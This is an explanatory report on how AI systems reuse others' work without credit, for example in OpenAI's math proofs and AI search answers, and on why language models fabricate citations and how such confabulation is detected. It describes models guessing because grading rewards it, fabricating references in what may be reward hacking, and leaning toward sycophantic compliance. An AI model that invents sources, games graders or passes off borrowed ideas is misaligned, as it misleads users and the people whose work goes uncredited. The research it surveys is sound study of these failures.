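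The other disputed result is in group theory, which studies sets of objects that combine according to fixed rules. A group is sofic if simpler groups can approximate it in a particular sense. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and OpenAI's paper proved that at least one is not. Scientific American reported that the key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

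Criticism of the soficity paper focused mainly on OpenAI's publicity. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at the University of Cambridge, said the two earlier papers disproved the claim that there had been no progress for a decade. But he also said OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas correctly in the paper itself. If so, the soficity paper is a weaker example of missing credit than the sphere packing paper, although Scientific American's article presents both as failures to cite properly.

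An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and is "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". The company planned small updates to the paper that week, "consistent with standard academic practice". It also removed the claim about a decade without progress from its announcement. Miller reported on 16 August that he had still received no answer.

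The reply covers correctness, which nobody had questioned, and offers corrections without saying whether a citation was missing. The announcement's passage on attribution says only that claiming human authorship for an AI-generated proof would be dishonest. Disclosing that a machine wrote the proof does not tell readers which people had the ideas behind it.

### An allegation about unpublished work

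The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, concerns unpublished work, though people often group it with these cases. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

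OpenAI denied this and said it had not seen the work. "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American (2026). Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, but OpenAI said those prompts could not have influenced its model.

In the sphere packing dispute, anyone can compare the 2016 paper with OpenAI's, but even a close match between the two proofs would not show whether one team had heard about the other's method or both had seen the same promising route. The relevant evidence is private, and concerns who told whom what, when OpenAI chose its approach, and what data went into its model. If the allegation were true, the offence would be closer to taking a colleague's idea from a conversation than to leaving out a reference. Liu notes that researchers also suspected that some of the ten August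 results drew on their unpublished work, which is hard to establish for the same reason.

### Is this "automated plagiarism"?

Mossel argues that cases like these follow from the way models work. The argument runs as follows:

1. Language models reproduce passages of their training text, so they probably reproduce ideas, proofs and research directions too, often in new words.
2. A model keeps no record that links its output to particular sources, so it presents such material without credit.
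3. The training data is secret, so users can't tell a new idea from a borrowed one, and many will claim it as new.
4. Many researchers now write with these models, so much of the recent literature probably contains ideas taken from others without credit.

The first step is a reasonable guess. Models reproduce long passages mainly from text that occurs many times in their training data, and a specialised argument from one 2016 paper may occur only a few times. The unit distance proof supports this step better than any test of copied text, because the model's own working there seems to point to the source. The second step is sound for a model working from its weights. The fourth step is the weakest. Mossel relies on studies showing that many papers contain model-written text, but a researcher who asks a chatbot to polish a paragraph has not necessarily taken an idea from it.

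Independent rediscovery is a problem for the whole argument. If a result follows from standard techniques, two people working independently may well prove it the same way, and so may a model. Mossel's test for plagiarism is whether the training data contains a near-duplicate, but finding one shows only that the model could have learned the idea there. Still, a person can plausibly claim never to have seen a paper, which a company usually can't do if its model trained on much of the mathematical literature.

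It is also unclear whether models are worse than people. Human mathematicians often overlook earlier work. The problems in the DeepMind study that had old solutions were still marked open because nobody had noticed those solutions. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed heavy borrowing in 24% of the AI-written research documents they examined, but there is no comparable figure for human-written documents in which people looked just as hard for borrowing. Mossel's argument can explain why models omit credit, but without that figure we can't tell whether they omit it more often than the people who use them.

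Results from autumn 2026 rule out the strongest form of the claim, that models only retrieve what others have done. On 20 November, Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same day, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even without an outside force. Neither problem had an earlier solution for a model to repeat.

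However, a new theorem can rest on someone else's uncredited idea, as the sphere packing paper shows. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a small change to existing methods may solve even a famously difficult problem, and that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. Computer checking does not help with this. It shows that a formal proof follows from its stated assumptions, but not that the result is new, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research*. Computer checking may even make ideas harder to trace. According to Liu, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note.

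"Automated plagiarism" is a fair name for a real weakness of models working alone. When people asked the same models to search the literature, they found dozens of forgotten papers on Erdős problems. Developers and researchers can run such a search before publishing, and they are responsible if they choose to skip it.

### Reworded journalism in AI search

AI search assistants reuse other people's work far more routinely, because they write their answers from pages they retrieve. In an example from Friedmann, a user asks what causes climate change. The model condenses a scientific article on greenhouse gases, a news report on deforestation and a government report on industrial emissions into one sentence that lists all three causes without naming any of the documents.

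Few people would call that sentence plagiarism, because the causes of climate change are common knowledge. The case for plagiarism is stronger when the answer depends on original reporting, as with the Forbes story on Eric Schmidt's drone project, which Perplexity retold with only small buttons for credit. Investigative journalists may spend months establishing a fact that others can repeat in one sentence. To sue, a publisher needs more than the reuse of a fact, such as copied wording or a claim of unfair competition. Friedmann sees plagiarism and "semi-plagiarism" mainly as charges that can damage a search company's reputation.

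The available figures measure how many readers websites have lost, not how often AI answers fail to credit their sources. Friedmann cites one analysis in which ten large technology publications lost between 30% and 90% of their traffic from Google, and another estimate that click-throughs to websites fell by about 15% worldwide over a year. Readers may ignore a clear link, and traffic can fall for other reasons. Counting the answers that contain a link would not give the rate of proper credit either, because links can be wrong.

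### Why no general rate is known

AI companies have seldom published the total number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a rate. Adamczewski and Bloom, following a lecture by Tao, complain that companies announce successes but not failures, and that it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. OpenAI has since become somewhat more open about its attempts. In October 2026 it released 372 mathematical results and disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems to its model (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*), which gives a success rate of about 9%.

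It does not give a rate of uncredited reuse, which would require experts to check all 372 results for earlier ideas. They would have little evidence besides the proofs, because only ten results came with the prompts OpenAI had used and a summary of the model's attempts. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling those summaries "reasoning traces". Mossel would also want the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself and a complete transcript of the work.

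The known cases are not a representative sample either. Experts looked closely at the unit distance and sphere packing proofs because they were major news, and Miller noticed the missing reference because it was to his own paper. A borrowed lemma in an ordinary paper may go unnoticed because nobody who would recognise it reads the paper. This suggests that there are more cases than anyone has reported. But famous results may also be unusual, since the most ambitious proofs draw on the most sources.

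Researchers would also have to agree on what to count. The unit distance proof did not copy a whole solution, but it lacked references for several ideas that deserved them. Journalism would need another standard, because news organisations themselves often repeat facts that a rival reported first.

Controlled tests could answer narrower questions. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of the most interesting Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI models $300 of computing for each one. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. The literature contained no complete solutions, so a model could not solve a problem simply by recalling one, but the test doesn't grade whether models credit the ideas they use. Mossel suggests comparing how well models answer questions about older and newer findings, which would show how much they depend on having seen the answer.

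The First Proof project comes closest to measuring credit directly. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not yet published, and the organisers ran four AI systems on them. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them, and assessed both the proofs and the accuracy of the citations. Repeating this procedure on a few hundred problems, with human submissions mixed in, would provide the missing comparison between models and people.

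## Why do language models invent facts and sources?

Language models invent sources for two main reasons. First, they are trained to produce likely text, and when a model cannot recall or work out a detail, a wrong answer looks as likely as the right one. Second, developers' later training of models to decline such questions is unreliable, and most tests of models give no credit for declining.

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama 4 model each gave a different title, year (2002, 2005 and 2007) and university. All the titles and years were wrong. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

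### Why true training text still leads to errors

The first stage of training, called pretraining, produces a base model, which imitates the text in its corpus. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, asked whether a base model would make errors even if every statement in the corpus were true. They proved that it usually would, by showing that writing valid text is at least as hard as judging whether text is valid. The argument turns the model into a judge:

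1. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
2. Make a test in which half the statements are true ones of the kind found in the corpus and half are errors picked at random.
3. Classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise.
4. Call the share of wrong classifications err_judge.

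If err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, then:

err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V| / |E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the share of real text that lies above the threshold in step 3 and the share of the model's output that does.

The bound holds because both kinds of judging error lead to writing errors. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model writes that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. If the judge rejects many true statements, much of the real text falls below that threshold, and about the same share of a calibrated model's output must fall below it too. Since false statements far outnumber true ones, most of that output is wrong.

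The bound can be very close to the model's real error rate. Suppose a model has to give birthdays it has never seen, and it assigns equal probability to all 365 days. Each date has a probability of 1/365, slightly below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. Its only mistakes are rejecting the true dates, which makes err_judge 1/2. Since δ is zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's real error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

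The result requires errors to greatly outnumber valid answers, so this version is of little use for true-or-false questions. The proof also assumes a corpus without errors, though errors in the corpus should only make the model err more. Finally, the model must be reasonably calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining ensures this, because if δ were large, simply scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would improve its score on the training task.

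A badly calibrated model can escape the bound. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it is useless as an imitation of its corpus. A program with a list of stored answers and a calculator could also avoid errors by declining all other questions. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger result, a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. But they count any mismatch between a model's output and the correct answer as hallucination. That definition would presumably include "I don't know", so the two results need not conflict.

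### Facts that appear only once

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, notes that some errors, such as misspellings, disappear as models get larger because spelling follows consistent patterns that they can learn. A model can't work out a pet's birthday from patterns, so it has to guess unless it has seen the date.

The number of facts that a corpus mentions only once indicates how many it leaves out. Suppose someone reads 1,000 birth notices, and 200 of them are about people who appear in no other notice. The chance that the next notice will be about someone new is then roughly 20%. Alan Turing devised this estimate. Kalai and colleagues apply it to a training corpus of N question-and-answer examples, of which a share s concern a question that appears exactly once. For arbitrary facts, they prove that with at least 99% probability:

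err ≥ s − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of a billion examples are one-offs and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound is about 19%. With a million examples, the bound drops to about 8% because the third term is much larger. The usual summary, that the error rate is at least the share of facts seen once, is therefore accurate only for very large collections.

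A model may remember facts that appeared only once in its training data, and the theorem does not require it to get them wrong. The errors come from facts that never appeared there, and the number that appeared once only helps to estimate how many of those there are.

Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly linearly with the share of one-off facts. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucination rate. Both results fit the theory. However, nobody can calculate the bound for a commercial chatbot without its training data, and Santosh Vempala, who co-developed the theory, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

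Models can also make errors when the question contains the answer. In 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It received the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Working step by step helps with a problem like this, but it can't supply a fact, such as a person's birthday, that was missing from the training data.

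### Why grading rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and answer questions, a stage called post-training. This stage could teach the model to decline to answer whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues also claim that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this.

Most such tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 60% sure of an answer can expect 0.6 points from giving it and 0 from abstaining. Even at 1% confidence, guessing is the better choice. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the expected score for guessing becomes:

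0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

If a test deducts t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above t, so below that threshold it should abstain. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues give 2 in their paper, but their formula gives 3.) They propose stating the threshold in the instructions of mainstream tests, though whether this changes how models behave is an empirical question.

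"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still score "I don't know" below a reasonable answer that contained invented details. Adding a separate test for hallucination would therefore do little to change developers' incentives, because a model that guesses when unsure would still do better on the other tests than an equally knowledgeable model that abstains. A search tool does not remove the incentive either, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

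The arithmetic is right, but how strongly these tests shape the models is less certain, since a developer may use a leaderboard to choose between versions without training on its scores. *Nature* published a journal version of the argument in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, according to the reading list in *Why it makes things up*. Developers also train models on human ratings, which create another incentive. *The System Hallucination Scale* notes that raters prefer answers that agree with them.

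### A test of the incentive on citations

Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and bad incentives, but they ran no experiment to separate the two. Naboulsi (2026) tried to do so in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, using 12 open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The models came from three families, each with a base model and three later stages of post-training. Each model answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine under several sets of instructions. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one reference that was fabricated, or that was real but did not support the claim.

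| Models | Prompt does not mention citations | Prompt asks for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for citations more than doubled the rate in post-trained models. Answer length does not explain the increase, because a prompt that asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources produced a rate 28 points lower. The low rates for base models partly reflect how rarely they cite anything. The base version of OLMo 2 included citations in only about 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version.

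To test whether models fabricate sources because training rewards it or because they cannot answer correctly, Naboulsi asked for well-known works, real but obscure works, and works that do not exist. If post-training rewards answers that merely look well sourced, Naboulsi expected it to increase fabrication most for the obscure works. Post-training raised fabrication for obscure works from about 5% to 57%, but this increase was not significantly steeper than the one for well-known works.

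Naboulsi concludes that a faulty reward is a possible but unproven cause. A simple program that scored only surface features of citations rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. This shows that a careless grader would reward fabrication, but not that any developer used such a grader. Training models to follow instructions could also explain the results, since a model trained this way will supply two references when a user asks for two. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and comparing the resulting models.

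### How a familiar name can suppress "I don't know"

Other researchers have looked inside models to find what makes them answer or decline. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each list down into a few components from a large set. Many of these components, usually called features, correspond to something a person can recognise.

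The team asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for features that were active almost only on one of the two groups. Some features worked for all four types of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

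To test whether these features affect the answer, the researchers changed their strength while the model was running. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model refused almost every question, including one about a famous player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it invented facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously refused to discuss. But across 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

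Ferrando and colleagues also found how an unknown name interferes with recall. Later parts of the model normally use the name to retrieve facts associated with it, but the "unknown" feature makes them give the name less weight. The features came from the base model but also controlled refusals in the chatbot, which suggests that post-training used a signal that pretraining had already produced.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was simply continuing text, it completed a sentence about which sport "Michael Batkin" plays with "pickleball". When used as a chatbot, it replied that it could find no record of such a person. The researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any conversation. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress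 the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random.

This mechanism can misfire when a model recognises a name but cannot recall the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. It also declined, without any suppression, when asked for a paper by the less famous Josh Batson.

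The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal range to get clear effects. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer the question about Michael Jordan, so other parts of the model must also affect whether it answers. The experiments also used small or older models, and larger recent ones may work differently.

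### The same fact under another name

Recall can also fail because a question uses the wrong name for something the model has learned about. In April 2026, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues tested 13 models on 14,672 facts in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They asked about each fact using the title of the subject's Wikipedia article and at least one other name that redirects there, which gave 15,888 pairs of questions.

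Changing only the name in the question often changed whether the answer was correct. Pythia 12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Pseudonyms and abbreviations had the largest effect, and differences in spelling and punctuation had the smallest. Initials such as "NYT" for The New York Times were especially difficult. Larger models were often more consistent, but none was fully consistent.

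Sometimes the less standard name led to a better answer. Pythia gave baseball as José García Castro's sport, but correctly gave soccer when the question called him Pepillo II. A few of these correct answers may be lucky guesses, because the questions had short answers and a model can often guess a sport or an occupation.

For models with public training data, Nishida and colleagues also counted how often each name appeared in that data. Accuracy was related to the frequency of the particular name, and often also to the combined frequency of all names for the same person or thing. So models partly connect the different names rather than storing a separate set of facts for each.

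This complicates the theory of one-off facts, which assumes each fact is written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that having several ways to write a fact could lead to more errors. A model may be trained on a fact many times and still get it wrong when a question uses a rare name for its subject, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the fact was missing from the training data.

### What happens when a model invents a reference

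A reference combines a format that the model has seen millions of times with details that it may never have seen. The model learns from these examples that a year follows the authors and that page numbers follow the volume. The topic narrows down the likely title words, journals and authors, but the volume and page numbers are arbitrary and cannot be inferred from it. The model can therefore produce a perfectly formatted reference even if it cannot recall any paper on the subject.

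*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the invented decision from the Avianca lawsuit, fits this description. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, lecture notes by Horokh and Rizzo (2026), gives a smaller example. When asked what PGGB stands for, Claude Sonnet 4 suggested "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which fits the letters but is not a real organisation.

A model can recall most details of a reference and still get the reference wrong. If a reference has six parts and the model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, the whole reference is correct only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the time. Many of the incorrect references would be real works with a wrong page or year, while some would combine parts of different works. Naboulsi counted a wrong year or journal as an ordinary error but a real title with another work's authors as a fabrication. By that rule, the real paper that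 Claude credited to Karpathy would probably count as a fabricated reference.

The request also makes invention more likely. It often names a well-known author or subject, which may keep the model from saying "I don't know" even if it can't recall a suitable paper. After the model has written an author's name and a year, the most probable next tokens form a title, because references in the training text rarely stop there to say that the title is unknown. If this explanation is right, models should invent more papers for famous researchers than for obscure ones whose work they recall equally badly. The Karpathy and Batson examples fit this prediction, but two questions are too few to test it.

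### Where the two accounts agree

In both accounts, base models normally guess, and post-training adds abstention. In both, a model also often has usable information about what it can and cannot recall. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, but less closely afterwards. In smaller models, the "known" and "unknown" features carry similar information, and researchers have built detectors from such signals.

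The Anthropic research shows that post-training creates a tendency to decline to answer, while Kalai and colleagues argue that it rewards guessing. Both can be true of the same model, because a developer may train it to decline questions about unknown people and then choose the version with the highest test scores. But nobody has measured how much each of these influences contributes to what a current chatbot invents.

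Neither account explains why a model so often fails to use the information it has. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a particular film or player, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it had got entirely wrong. The accounts also do little to explain why a model misattributes claims when a search tool has supplied the right document. The model then doesn't have to guess a missing fact or recognise an unfamiliar name, yet it may still cite the document for something the document does not contain.

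## Can confabulation be detected from the model's own behaviour?

Confabulation can often be detected from the model's own behaviour, because many invented answers change when someone repeats the question, and others leave signs in the model's probabilities or activations. But a model that gives the same false answer every time looks much like one that knows the answer. The methods below don't look anything up, so they are useful when no source is available. Researchers usually score these detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

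### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues set out to detect arbitrary confabulation, where the invented answer varies from one attempt to the next. When they asked a model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

Counting different wordings would not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Their method therefore compares meanings:

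1. Sample ten answers to the question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A second language model judges this with the question in view.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and scale the totals so that they sum to 1. If the model's probabilities are not available, use each group's share of the ten answers instead.
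4. Calculate the entropy of the groups, where p is the probability or share of each one:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a model gives a person's birthplace as Leeds six times, York three times and Hull once. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and it would reach its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30, if each answer had a different meaning.

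Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on five question sets: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. The table shows the average over all 30 combinations.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True): the model reads its own answers, and the score is the probability it gives to the main one being true | 0.698 |
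| Entropy without grouping answers by meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

The version that only counts answers did about as well as the one that uses probabilities. The test included every kind of wrong answer, even errors a model had learned from false training text, so 0.790 may understate how well the method detects arbitrary confabulation.

The grouping step can separate answers that agree. When the team asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups because the year does not entail the exact date, and so it flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

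A long answer contains many claims, and a second attempt may cover different ones, so Farquhar and colleagues tested each claim separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The semantic entropy of those answers detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true.

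Anyone who tries this by hand should repeat the question in a new conversation. In the same conversation, the model's earlier answer is part of the text it continues, so its agreement with that answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct, as the Avianca case showed.

### Cheaper versions and later tests

Generating ten extra answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to get the same information from a single answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained classifiers to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations, and found that this worked even before the model began its answer. These classifiers predicted errors better on new tasks than classifiers trained directly on right and wrong answers, but worse on familiar tasks. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) still samples several answers but groups them by their embeddings, which avoids the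 entailment checks. However, different answers that look alike, such as G12C and G12D, could end up in one group.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, used only the first meaningful token of one answer. They took the 100 most probable candidates for that token, calculated the entropy H of their probabilities, and defined confidence as:

confidence = 1 − H / ln 100

If one candidate has all the probability, confidence is 1. If ten candidates are equally likely, H is ln 10 and confidence is 0.5. They compared this with other methods on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights:

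| Method | Answers generated | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.820 |
| Share of ten samples that mean the same as the main answer | 11 | 0.793 |
| Share of ten samples with the same wording as the main answer | 11 | 0.791 |
| Confidence the model states, from 0 to 100 | 1 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence outperformed agreement in meaning by a statistically clear margin in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so the two methods are best regarded as performing equally well. But first-token confidence requires only about an eleventh as much generation. All the questions had short answers, and the method would probably do worse on references, because a model may give the first author's surname with high confidence and then confabulate the title.

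Semantic entropy did much worse in a broader comparison. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers to 17 datasets. The table gives average AUROC on the eight question-answering datasets for two of the models.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.644 |
| Checking whether sampled answers contradict the main one | 0.737 | 0.629 |
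| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.587 |
| Average token probability (perplexity) | 0.760 | 0.672 |
| P(True), for a single answer | 0.716 | 0.739 |
| Classifier that predicts semantic entropy from activations | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| Classifier trained on activations from right and wrong answers | 0.810 | 0.740 |

Semantic entropy did worse than plain token probability on all four models that Li and colleagues tested fully. They sampled five answers instead of ten, and some of the datasets were multiple-choice or supplied a passage, which leaves less room for arbitrary invention. The trained classifiers also had an advantage because they learned from other examples in the same datasets. Even so, the 0.790 reported in 2024 is hard to treat as typical. No type of detector was best everywhere, and all were weak on summaries, where the highest score for any of the four models was about 0.70.

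Some of the detectors' apparent success may come from simpler clues, such as the length of an answer. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) cites evidence that length alone predicts errors surprisingly well. Scores also depend on how the answers are marked. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), one entropy-based detector for a Llama model scored 0.663 when answers were marked by a formula that counts shared words, and 0.717 when they were marked by a language model.

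Measuring uncertainty only in the final answer can also fail for models that write out their reasoning first. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested such models on questions about images. The entropy of the final answer performed worse than chance, with an AUROC below 0.5, while the entropy of the reasoning text had an AUROC of 0.786. The reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model starts writing it, so any uncertainty is in the reasoning text. A method that uses only the first token of the answer could therefore miss it.

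### Probes that flag invented names

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Unlike semantic entropy, it needs labelled examples. For short questions, researchers can label the model's answers by comparing them with an answer key. Long answers are harder to label because the same sentence can contain both true and false details.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, asked open models for long, detailed answers on medicine, law, famous people and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates, places and citations in the answers, searched the web for each one and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The team counted the last two as invented, so they probably mislabelled some true but obscure details. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of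 50 items. In a separate test with errors planted in rewritten Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

The simplest probe takes the list of activations h for a token from a layer near the end of the model, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

Pr(token is part of an invented item) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. The probe gives every token a score as the model writes it, and an item's score is the highest among its tokens. The highest score is more useful than the average because the mistake may be in a single token, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002".

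A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B on two sets of long answers, on short trivia answers and on mathematics problems. One of the long-answer sets uses medical questions that the probes were not trained on.

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
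| Token probability (perplexity) | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.812 | 0.780 |
| Token entropy | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.842 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.810 | 0.793 |
| Simple probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 | 0.864 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 | 0.875 |

The probes' advantage was largest on long answers, which are also the most common in practice. It was less consistent on trivia, where token entropy scored 0.938 and the simple probe 0.918 with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

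A probe with an AUROC of 0.905 still makes many mistakes. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of genuine items, the stronger probe caught 72% of the invented ones in long factual answers. If 100 of every 1,000 items were invented, it would flag 72 of those and 90 genuine ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a score was too high. The answers it still gave were more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. They consider the method too unreliable for production use.

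The probes also test for invented items rather than false connections between real ones, so they are better suited to detecting fabricated references than misattribution. If a lawyer's brief cites a real decision for something that isn't in the decision, there may be no invented name for the probe to find.

### Neurons tied to invention

A probe normally takes thousands of numbers as input. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a few neurons, the individual units inside a network's layers, would be enough to predict a wrong answer. They trained a classifier on right and wrong trivia answers, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and kept the neurons whose activity predicted a wrong answer. These made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in each of six models.

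In Llama 3.3 70B, the selected neurons distinguished right from wrong trivia answers with 82.7% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for the same number of random neurons. Accuracy was 96.7% on questions about things that do not exist, such as who makes the fictitious medicine "volor pri octacap". But in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on such questions was only 43.1%, lower than with random neurons.

Gao and colleagues then made the neurons more or less active while the models were running. Increasing the activity generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons produce a general tendency to comply with the user, which includes supplying an answer when the model has none.

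A re-test supports the detection result but not the idea that these particular neurons are special. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B with three sets of questions. Using nine of the model's 348,160 neurons, they detected wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.811. The AUROC was 0.974 on biomedical questions, using eight neurons, and 0.628 on general web questions, using four. They had made the task easier by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or incorrectly in all ten.

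Cavus and colleagues examined 22 neurons across the three sets, and 19 of them behaved very similarly to neurons the procedure did not select. When they resampled the training data, the procedure chose partly different neurons. No neuron appeared in all three sets. The selected neurons seem to be interchangeable members of larger groups.

Switching off the nine trivia neurons reduced the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues count this as evidence of a causal effect, but switching off random neurons in the same layers reduced accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop was not specific to the trivia neurons. Switching off supposed hallucination neurons did not make the answers more accurate either.

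### When the model repeats the same falsehood

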